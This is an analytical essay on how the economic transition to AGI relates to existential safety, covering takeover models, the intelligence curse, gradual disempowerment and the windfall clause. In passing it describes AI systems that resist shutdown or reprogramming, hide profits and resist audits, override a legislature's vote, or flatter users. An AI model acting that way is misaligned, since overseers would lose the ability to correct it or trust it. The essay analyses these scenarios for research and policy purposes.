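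In the model, an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses between two worlds. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. After a takeover, consumption grows much faster because slow human decisions no longer hold it back. The table gives the planner's limits when growth after takeover is 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

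| What the planner would accept | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date for certain extinction, in years after takeover | 42 | 196 | 379 |
| Highest chance of extinction at takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Highest chance of non-corrigible AI that causes extinction after 50 years, given a 0.003% chance of extinction at takeover | any | 1.2% | none |

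Growiec and Prettner prefer the middle column, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. When risk aversion is above 1, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of extinction. The limit on immediate risk falls from 45% to 0.28% between the first two columns, so the answer depends heavily on the level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner warn that estimates from individuals may not show how humanity as a whole should weigh its extinction.

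Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction at takeover. They conclude that the world spends far too little on alignment research and that people must solve alignment before a takeover, because afterwards the AI would prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it. This sets a deadline for alignment but doesn't imply that economic planning should wait.

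The model can't establish how likely doom is, and Growiec and Prettner say their values for the four probabilities are only illustrative. The model also can't test premise 1, because it contains no shares, courts or benefits. It uses a single path of consumption for everybody, so it can't show whether shareholders would fare better than other people under an AI that had taken over. The calculation of immediate risk assumes that misaligned AI kills everyone. A willingness to pay for safety also doesn't show how much safety the money would buy.

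Growiec and Prettner consider what a powerful AI might do if it cared about human welfare in general. An AI maximizing average consumption would ignore how that consumption was distributed. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. In both cases the AI's goals would determine who got what, and it could override any property rights that conflicted with them. An economic settlement made beforehand could therefore become irrelevant even if people survived the takeover comfortably.

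### Total takeover and partial misalignment

Premise 1 treats loss of control as a single event with a single result, but AI systems could escape control to very different degrees.

In a total takeover, AI systems control every means of enforcing a claim. If they are indifferent to people and can coordinate, premise 1 is right, because nobody can make them pay. Comparative advantage gives them no reason to spare people if the land and energy people use are worth more than the work people do. If many AI systems still depend on property law, shares might keep some value for a while, but it would be unwise to count on that.

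In partial misalignment, people can't correct some AI systems, but courts, tax offices and armed forces are damaged and still function. If the AI systems running a third of a country's largest companies hid profits and resisted audits while the government kept control of the banks, a national dividend would shrink but still arrive. A fund with shares in many companies would lose less than a fund with shares in one. A benefit office with its own records and staff who could make payments by hand might keep people fed while engineers dealt with the faulty systems.

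Some preparations would be useful mainly if alignment failed. In Growiec and Prettner's last failure mode, the AI stops working, and whether people survive depends on the state of the world at that moment. Food stores, machinery that people could run without AI, and workers who remembered how to run it would all improve their chances.

Partial misalignment may not last, because people could either repair the damage or hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they had no control left, a process known as gradual disempowerment. A good economic plan might then provide only some years of income. Those years would still be worth something to the people who lived through them, and would give them time to regain control.

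The premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that losing control would greatly reduce the expected value of economic plans, by an amount that depends on how often the loss is partial. The earlier worked example, which gave alignment a 70% chance of success and aligned AI a 90% chance of making up for a missing plan, can show how much this matters. Suppose that a third of misaligned worlds are only partly misaligned and are worth 0.3 without a working plan and 0.6 with one, while the rest are worth nothing. A unit of planning then adds 0.013 to expected value, up from 0.007. A unit of alignment work adds 0.017, down from 0.019, because the failures it prevents are less bad on average. Alignment work still adds more, but if half of the misaligned worlds were only partly misaligned, each would add 0.016.

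## Whether aligned AI would settle the economic questions

The second premise of the survival-first argument is that people who have aligned AI can use it to settle economic questions later. Whether they do depends on who instructs the AI and what those people want.

### Aligned with whom

A hypothetical country of 100 people has a yearly income of $10 million. Wages make up $6 million, or $60,000 per person, and the other $4 million goes to the ten people who own all the capital. Aligned AI then takes over all the work. The country's income grows fivefold, to $50 million, and wages fall to zero.

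If the AI obeys its ten owners, they receive the whole $50 million, and the other 90 people have no income unless someone gives them one. Restoring their $60,000 each would cost $5.4 million, about 11% of what the owners receive. The AI could design the payment scheme in minutes, but the owners would have to ask for it. The 90 can no longer pressure the owners by refusing to work. They can still vote for a tax, which helps if the government can collect it from people who own all the productive machinery.

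Preparation for this case can happen before anyone has won the AI race, while legislators can still decide who may own such systems and companies can still bind themselves, for example by promising shares to a public fund. Some people think preparing is pointless because benevolent winners would share without being forced to and nobody could force selfish ones, but that reasoning applies only after someone has won.

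If the AI obeys a government, the 90 are better placed, at least in a democracy, because they have most of the votes. But officials disagree with one another, so somebody has to decide whose orders the AI follows. An AI that followed the head of government personally would give that person soldiers and clerks who never refused an order, which no president has today. More people would have a say if the AI followed the law as the courts interpret it. Even a generous democracy might share only with its own citizens. In 2024 about 13% of the world's population lived in liberal democracies, and American voters seem unlikely to pay a basic income to people in China or Russia.

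The third possibility is an AI that acts on good values whatever its owners or rulers want. Supporters of the survival-first view can then reply that a fair distribution would follow without any economic plan. But somebody would have to build such a system, and the companies and governments paying for it would be giving up their power over it. One suggestion is that the group controlling an obedient AI could use it to design a second AI with good values, check the design carefully, and then let the second AI govern, but this also depends on what the group wants.

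For the reply to hold, the AI must also prevail when powerful people object. Suppose the legislature votes against sharing the $50 million. If the AI respects the vote, it can only try to persuade legislators. If it overrides the vote and nobody can stop it, people have lost control of AI, even if it treats them kindly. As with Growiec and Prettner's non-corrigible AI, people would depend entirely on its values having been right from the start.

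### How the intelligence curse works

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why people who control obedient AI might choose not to share. They argue that powerful actors (states, companies and large bureaucracies) look after ordinary people because those people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt.

Today a government that wants more revenue has reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, because educated and secure citizens earn more and pay more tax. A software company short of programmers offers them high salaries and perks such as free laundry. Once AI does the same work better and for less money, these investments no longer pay off. Companies stop hiring and then start laying people off. Income tax revenue falls along with wages, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies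 and the firms that use AI. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine would take a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse had begun.

A government that can't tax people's work gains little from educating them. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but that doesn't give the government a reason to pay for schools. People without wages also have less money to press their demands. Governments also compete with each other, so one that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest everything.

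Drago and Laine argue that an economy could grow even if most people bought very little, in reply to the objection that companies need customers. States, companies and wealthy owners could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves, and pursue their own aims, such as military strength or a colony on Mars.

A single winner would face no competition, so it might be free to be generous. Drago and Laine think one winner is less likely than several rivals. They also think a single winner is dangerous to hope for, because nobody could do anything about one that turned out to be corrupt.

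This account doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. Good alignment might even bring on the curse sooner, since owners would hesitate to replace people with systems they couldn't trust.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Drago and Laine base the idea on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Rulers who live on oil money need taxpayers less, so they have less reason to invest in them.

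One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak. The country has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But no ruler has yet collected rents from untapped minerals, and the country's long history of war is an obvious alternative explanation for its poverty.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The amount of resource income can't explain this difference.

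The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services, while those who feel safe keep the money. Rulers who don't need people's labour may therefore still share money with them. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones could spot most plots early and defeat an uprising. It could also return to repression once the threat had passed.

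Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 for each citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. They call Norway's path narrow. Still, several of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which already has elections and independent courts, so Norway may be a better guide to its future than Equatorial Guinea.

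Norway's example doesn't settle the matter, though, because most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. No country has tried to stay democratic without needing its citizens to work. The nearest example may be retired people, who do little paid work but receive large sums from the government in rich democracies. They vote in large numbers, but workers also support their pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI would have no such reason to expect to need a basic income one day.

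AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and their workers, whereas AI is likely to keep improving. Oil states also need human soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could eventually replace them.

Evidence from oil states supports the claim that a government has less reason to invest in people when it stops depending on their work, but not the claim that it then stops sharing the wealth. How much it shares seems to depend heavily on which institutions already exist when the money arrives, so aligned AI could lead to very different distributions in different countries.

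### Whether today's wealth would carry over

Laine argues that money will matter more than ever after AGI, though people sometimes say it won't matter, and he and Drago included this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. Turning money into results is surprisingly hard today because the most talented people are rare, hard to recognize and often uninterested in working for whoever pays most. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. An AI as good as the best engineers would remove this obstacle, since anyone who could afford the computers could run as many copies as they liked.

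A person who starts with nothing would then have no way to catch up. Today a founder with a good idea and a talented team can beat a rich competitor, but after AGI the competitor could fund hundreds of AI-run attempts at the same idea. Laine expects existing inequalities to become permanent, even if a basic income keeps everyone comfortable. Governments could still redistribute wealth by law, but he points to historical research suggesting that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy.

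Others doubt that people who are wealthy now would stay wealthy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* examines the hope that humanity could live as rentiers, collecting the profits of an economy to which it contributed little. The essay accepts that this could happen, and that it may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but disputes that ownership would keep people in charge. One difficulty is that an index fund holds only existing companies that are open to investors, while the most valuable companies of a fast-changing economy might not exist yet or might be closed to the public. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Stock market listings would remove that barrier, but later companies might grow just as large before the public could buy in.

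Property also becomes riskier to rely on when people can't work. A pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing else, whereas a worker can rebuild her savings from her wages. After AGI, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend on the state to enforce their property claims.

Both arguments could be right, because capital as a whole might gain while many of today's owners lost out. That would complicate planning. If today's holdings keep their value, spreading ownership before AGI has a lasting effect. If they don't, a public fund of today's shares might lose value along with private holdings, and a legal right to tax or take a stake in whichever companies later succeed would be worth more.

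### Losing influence without a takeover

The intelligence curse leaves at least some people in power, but Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a process, which they call gradual disempowerment, that could leave none. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because none of the three depends on them any longer, and this can happen without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) examines this account critically.

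In the economy, firms replace workers with AI, and later decision-makers too. In culture, AI systems come to write most of the news, songs and arguments that people meet. Communities used to fall behind if their beliefs stopped members from working or having children, but that check disappears once AI does the work, so more harmful beliefs could spread. In politics, AI administrators run an efficient state in which citizens have little part. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people who lose income also lose political influence, which gives the government less reason to protect their income.

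On this account, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Every system might do exactly what its company or ministry wanted while those organizations drifted away from what people need. The process could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes land and energy that AI-run organizations might put to other uses.

Competition would keep the process going. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that those who hand more over to AI will win at the expense of those who hand over less, with every handover putting more resources beyond human control. Suppose the managers of one company tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The managers of a rival give the same instruction but add that people must stay in charge. The first company will probably win, and its managers may no longer be running it. But this example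 depends on the loser disappearing. If both companies can survive, or if the law makes both keep people in charge, the pressure to hand over control is much weaker.

If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, the economic transition and existential safety are partly the same subject. An economic policy that kept voters in control of tax revenue after wages had disappeared, for example, could also help prevent a permanent loss of human control. The earlier example assumed that planning improves only the value of a future without catastrophe. Suppose a unit of planning also raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by half a percentage point. With a 90% chance that aligned AI makes up for a missing plan, the gain from planning would rise from 0.007 to about 0.012, still below the 0.019 from alignment work. To match alignment work, planning would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe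 by about 1.3 percentage points.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, argues that without misalignment, gradual disempowerment would leave power with a few people, since somebody would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can cheaply run more of them, which might push wages down to the cost of keeping the systems running. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than half. In culture, AI may supply the songs and stories, but people with money still choose what to buy, and others will notice and copy those who choose well.

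The author also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself, because people are often selfish and badly informed, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they would. This is persuasive where people can take the decision back, as a client can dismiss a lawyer. In self-described "very rough" notes, the author guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

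Even if this reply is right, it does little to support the second premise. It makes humanity as a whole seem less likely to lose control, but only by accepting that most people could lose their economic power while a small group keeps its own, in which case aligned AI would have settled the economic questions in that group's favor.

Defenders of the gradual account argue that even the group at the top would not be safe. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. In the same way, a chief executive or president might remain formally in charge of an organization that AI runs for its own continued growth. Critics answer that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The example shows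 that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they fail to notice the loss.

Leaders might also knowingly let AI take over in the long run. A ruler could accept an arrangement that made him rich and powerful for the next hundred years and left everything to his AI afterwards. Rivals who cared more about the distant future might have to accept similar terms to keep up.

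Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their votes may act long before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching.

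This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of smooth, unopposed decline. But Jedlička describes how events could change course and doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. Strikes and tax revolts work best while employers and governments still need people, so opposition that formed late would have less leverage.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes the opposite complaint, that Kulveit and colleagues assume too much about society's ability to correct itself. Their account starts with institutions that still serve people well enough to notice and fix mistakes. The author asks whether a public that already struggles to establish what is true could recognize the problem and agree on a response. The post also discusses a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which adds short-sighted policy as a mechanism of disempowerment. A country could have both Jedlička's protesters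 and this confused public, and nobody has good evidence about which would matter more.

### Using AI to solve the problems AI causes

Some people who work on AI safety now say that solving alignment would not be enough. They argue that even if researchers knew how to make AI do what its creators intend, developers racing one another might not apply the solution properly. The first organization with advanced AI might also gain lasting military, economic and political dominance. If it declined to dominate anyone, people without paid work would still have no leverage over those who had the wealth.

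Two popular remedies would leave much of the problem unsolved. Releasing the AI models to everyone doesn't make people equal, because whoever has the most computers can run the most copies. A basic income supports people only as long as someone keeps paying it to them for nothing in return, and in countries without AI companies, the money would have to come from abroad.

People who make the argument say that the natural response, leaving these problems to AI, may not work because AI capable enough to solve them is also what causes them. They add that any weaker AI that arrives before the problems may not be good enough to solve them.

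This answer assumes that AI becomes able to cause the problems and able to solve them at about the same time. Either ability could easily come first. An AI might become excellent at designing tax systems while robots were still bad at plumbing and nursing, so its help would arrive before many of the job losses. But Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before it gives societies much better ways to coordinate. Nobody has shown which order is more likely.

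Another weakness of the answer is that economic problems often persist after people have found workable remedies, so more intelligence may not be enough to solve them. Governments already know how to send cash to poor families, for example, but many choose not to send much. A superintelligence could find a cheaper or more popular remedy, but governments would still have to choose to adopt it.

Even if the AI were certain to be competent, a 50% chance that the people in charge would ask for a fair settlement would limit the chance of AI making up for a missing plan to at most 50%. That is well below the 75% at which alignment work and planning were equally useful in the earlier worked example. The willingness of future owners and rulers to ask for a fair settlement is much harder to estimate than the competence of future AI, because it depends on who those people turn out to be.

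### What abundance and good advice would need

Supporters of the survival-first view can reply that great wealth makes owners' unwillingness to share much less of a problem. In the country of 100 people, the owners had to give up 11% of their income to restore everyone else's wages when total income grew fivefold. If it grew fiftyfold, they would have to give up only about 1%. One of the ten owners could then pay the whole cost with 11% of his own income, even if the other nine gave nothing.

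The same reasoning applies to the whole world, though it takes far more growth. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, their fortunes would have to double about 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for each person on Earth. That would take roughly 375 years at 3% growth a year, but about eight years if AI made their wealth double every six months.

The reply works only if at least a few of the people in control care about everyone else and are free to act on it. This is more plausible for human owners than for the indifferent superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sunlight argument, since many rich people already give money away. Drago and Laine object that greed and competition have no natural limit, and point out that tensions between countries have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever. Two states in an arms race might think even 1% is too much to spare.

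Abundance also does not increase the supply of some things people care about, such as land in a given city or influence over a government. A family living comfortably on gifts from one generous owner would have no recourse if his heirs stopped paying.

A second reply is that aligned AI would help ordinary people defend themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them when their choices are about to reduce their wealth or power. A voter could ask which of two bills would protect her income in twenty years, and shareholders could ask whether a proposed reorganization would leave them with any control. Leaders of rival companies or countries could use their assistants to find agreements that all of them would keep.

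This could be an improvement on today, when good legal and financial advice is expensive. But it depends on people having assistants that work for them and can compete with those advising governments and large companies. A government might keep the most capable systems for itself, especially if it feared that citizens would use them to organize against it. An assistant under government supervision might also refuse to help anyone change the government. For reasons like these, Drago and Laine want developers eventually to align AI directly with individual users.

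For aligned AI to settle the economic questions, people would also have to want the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct a convincing version of the danger, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers. Most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so the companies supply those. A minority keeps using truthful assistants, but everyone else dismisses the minority's warnings as attacks on their way of life.

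Finally, the reply holds only if people still have some power when they get the advice. An assistant can tell a shareholder how to vote her shares or a citizen how to challenge a benefit cut in court. It can do much less for someone who owns nothing and lives under a government that ignores both votes and courts.

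## Whether economic planning before AGI is premature

Advice from aligned AI would help only people who still had some power to act on it, so it seems sensible to secure that power beforehand. Many people reply that it is too early to try. They say that nobody knows what the post-AGI economy will look like, that AI will soon plan it better than people can, and that the problems are too hard to solve in the time left. If they are right, postponing the work does little harm, as premise 3 of the survival-first argument requires.

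### Planning for an unknown economy

Opinions differ widely about what AI will do to work, as two examples from a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times in 2026 show. The International Labour Organization found that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3% of employment is in the most exposed category. Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, is certain that AI will do 80% of the economically valuable work in 80% of jobs, and sooner than most people believe. A government that relied on the 3.3% figure might hire more staff for its job centers, while one that believed Khosla would need a new way to pay for almost everything it does.

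The columnist thinks this uncertainty "justifies readiness, not complacency". *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, an essay on AI and labor, compares the task to preparing for a hurricane that may miss the city, and says the preparations will have done no harm if the skeptics turn out to be right about AI. Boarding up windows unnecessarily wastes only some plywood, but some economic policies would do more damage. A country that took half the stock of its AI companies before a boom that never came would have frightened investors and gained little. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the narrower claim that much of the useful preparation would waste little if nobody ended up needing it, and they favor measures that would help in many possible futures.

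One way to prepare without using many resources is to decide now what will happen if a particular change occurs. Anthropic's economic framework ties relief to unemployment of 5% or 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of very fast AI progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A conditional rule doesn't require a forecast, but people have to choose the right thing to measure. Unemployment might still be 4% after a few companies have gained most of the power that the rule should have limited.

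The objection that AI will do the planning better is harder to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the effective cognitive labor of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. Suppose AI does as much useful work on tax design this year as 100 economists, and that amount also grows twentyfold a year. After three years AI will have done 42,100 economist-years of work, while a team of ten people who start today will have done 30. If the team spent those years writing reports, its work would add very little. But if it spent them getting a law passed or a contract signed, no amount of later AI labor could have put that law or contract in place as early. The objection therefore counts heavily against early research but much less against early decisions.

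### Dickens's case against direct research

Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, is more pessimistic. He lists eight problems that would remain after somebody solved alignment, including permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. If AI transforms the world within ten years, he thinks researchers might with luck solve one of them, but almost certainly not all. Some resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and a mistake about any one of them could be catastrophic. If each problem had an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be about 0.4%.

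Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research:

- People could do research on strategy, looking for work that would help with every post-alignment problem at once. He counts his own essay as an example and expects the benefits to run out quickly, because at some point people have to choose a strategy and follow it.
- They could pause the development of the most advanced AI until they know how to solve these problems. He prefers this option, although he doubts that a pause is achievable or would necessarily help.
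- They could build human-level AI and use it to solve the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. But he expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, so superintelligence would probably arrive first unless people stopped it.
- They could try to steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. He knows of nobody working on this full-time, and AI companies would have to adopt whatever method the researchers found.

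Training an AI to be good at philosophy is difficult because people can't reliably grade the best work. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but Dickens doubts that they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. The AI would also have to act on its conclusions. Dickens says that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

One commenter, calebp, replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can, and that superintelligence would almost by definition be better than people at philosophy. Dickens could accept both points, since he mainly worries that the help will come too late or that nobody will act on it.

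One commenter on another copy of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gave the survival-first reply that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems too. Someone answered that nearly all current work aims at alignment in the narrow sense of AI that does what people want, and that this would leave the post-alignment problems unsolved. Another commenter thought most of the problems were governance questions that could be solved, except for moral error and parts of AI welfare.

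That last comment seems right about unemployment, since governments already have workable remedies and often choose not to use them. A public fund doesn't need a theory of the good society, though Dickens may be right that ten more years of research won't produce one. A commenter called Tax Geek, who studies inequality and concentrated power, wants a global pause but has no idea how to help bring one about. Tax Geek does have some idea how to reduce inequality, and added that research helps most when the researcher knows who could act on it and whether they have the power to do so.

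### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out conditions under which leaving a problem to aligned superintelligence doesn't work. The simplest is that the problem arrives first. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. More capable AI would come later, but the group would control it, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with the help of people who already had some. Job losses could also come early, as Drago and Laine expect.

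Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. Countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until superintelligence has helped them decide how to share what the probes find. An economic equivalent might be a temporary limit on how many of the best power station sites one AI company can buy.

The chance to deal with other problems comes well before the problems themselves, partly because early rules can set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly 60 years. Rules about who may own an asteroid could therefore govern an industry larger than Earth's whole economy. The first national dividend paid from AI profits, including its rules about who counts as a member of the public, might likewise become the model for later ones.

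Long lead times are another reason to plan early. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' notice. Faster science would not have shortened the notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a tenfold acceleration of technology to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years. The people in those positions when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it, so voters and shareholders have to choose them beforehand.

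Early work can also change when AI help arrives, what it is like and who gets it. Civil servants who handle sensitive matters in the US and Britain can't easily use the best publicly available models, and changing the rules on procurement and data privacy takes time. Good records of wages and job losses would let a government train useful economic models sooner. The guidelines developers write for a model's behavior influence whether a finance minister with a bad plan later gets a warning or flattery. Companies and governments may decide early whether the best advice goes to most citizens or only to a few leaders.

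MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that some work can wait. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for either now, though they would like a few people to become experts in them. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to settle the size of a post-AGI basic income today, because legislators could set it equally well next year, provided they can still collect the money.

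### A certain fifth or a chance of everything

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them.

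A guaranteed share can be worth more to both countries than a chance of getting everything, because each additional resource is worth less to someone who already has many. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0. For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. For the stronger country, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

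Once one country has won, it no longer gains from agreeing to share. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner, and handing over a fifth would reduce this to 0.89. The loser would give almost anything for that fifth but has nothing left to offer.

The range of agreements that benefit both sides shrinks as the stronger side becomes more likely to win, even before anyone has won. If the weaker side's chance of winning is *p*, it gains from any agreement that gives it a share larger than *p*². The stronger side gains as long as it gives up less than 1 − (1 − *p*)².

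| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share worth accepting | Largest share the stronger side would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A country with a 20% chance might be able to bargain for a third of the total, but if it waited until its chance had fallen to 5%, it could hope for less than a tenth.

These figures depend on the square root. If each side valued every additional unit as much as the last, neither would gain from a fair deal, and leaders who mainly wanted to be ahead of their rivals might refuse even a generous one. Such a deal also does little for people who aren't in the race. A cleaner in Ohio has no chance of owning the winning company, so its owners gain nothing by insuring themselves against her winning. Her leverage comes from her vote and her work, and the intelligence curse would weaken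 both. Within a country, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a broader agreement, such as a rule that no tiny group may take complete control of the government. Almost everyone in the United States might accept that rule now, but the people able to take control will resist it once they know who they are.

All of this assumes the winner keeps the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call making such promises credible "very challenging" but think AI could help. For example, two countries could build their automated armies so that each can check that the other's would obey the treaty. These tools would have to be ready, and trusted by both sides, before either pulled far ahead. Until then, transferring something is safer than promising it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. A country that hosts a third of the winner's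 data centers can at least threaten to switch them off if its share doesn't arrive.

### The windfall clause

Companies can make a similar promise by contract. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of their profits if those profits ever reach about 1% of the world's yearly output. Their example sets the share in bands, like an income tax.

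| Company's profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. This could help the poorest people a great deal, but divided equally among ten billion people it comes to about $49 each.

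The bands also make the total given away depend heavily on how many companies earn the profits. One company earning 9% of world output would give away about 1.6% of world output, while ten companies earning 0.9% each would together give away only 0.08%.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to sign because doing so costs little while such profits are unlikely, and earns goodwill from customers, employees and governments. They also think the low expected cost allows directors to sign under American law, which requires them to act in the company's interest. Both the incentive and the legal argument weaken as huge profits become more likely, so the opportunity ends once a company sees a clear prospect of them, perhaps well before AGI. In 2020 they warned that "the clock is ticking". Leading AI companies are now worth close to a trillion dollars each, so signing would probably cost them much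 more. Anthropic has recently made a similar conditional promise of 5% of its shares, though this gives away ownership rather than future profits.

Companies must also believe that their rivals will keep the agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats this as a central difficulty, because firms racing one another are already under strong pressure to deploy AI before it is safe.

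A winning company would have good reason to try to escape the windfall clause. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, a critique posted by Cullen (2022), the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines a company with profits of $11 trillion a year and says it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause. That figure is too high under the bands above. If world output were $110 trillion, the company would owe about $2 trillion, and it would not make sense to spend more than that to avoid a single payment. But even $2 trillion would give the company more reason to fight than any defendant has ever had in court.

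Even without a loophole, the company could break the contract and pay damages, if courts would not award as much as the missing donations. Drafters could try to fix the sum in advance, but English courts might strike out such a term as a penalty, according to *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who recommends getting a barrister's opinion.

As safeguards, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract cover parent companies and subsidiaries, and that money from selling a valuable AI system count as profit. Recipients could also own part of the company and have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these safeguards can't guarantee that the rule of law survives. They also cite OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits as a precedent. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025, and the nonprofit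 that would have received the excess got shares in the company instead.

An early mistake in a windfall clause is fairly easy to correct. Large payments begin only at very high profits, and the company and the recipients can agree to change the terms before then. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let an independent body replace the clause with a well-designed tax. If legislators put off taxing AI because they thought the companies had already promised enough, that mistake would be harder to undo.

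### Public stakes and taxes

Public ownership avoids some of these problems because the public holds its share before the profits arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends and give people inalienable votes. Companies would get used to public ownership early, whereas a windfall clause might require no payment until the company was strong enough to refuse. But boards commonly use "poison pills", which make takeovers too expensive, to stop anyone from acquiring even 10–15% of the shares. A legislature can get around this by requiring companies to issue the stock, as Sanders's bill would.

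A fund that buys shares gets fewer of them with the same money whenever the price rises, and a compulsory transfer is possible only until the companies become strong enough to defeat or evade the law. Both approaches are easier before anyone knows which company will win, because the fund can take a stake in all of them and no single group of owners has everything to lose.

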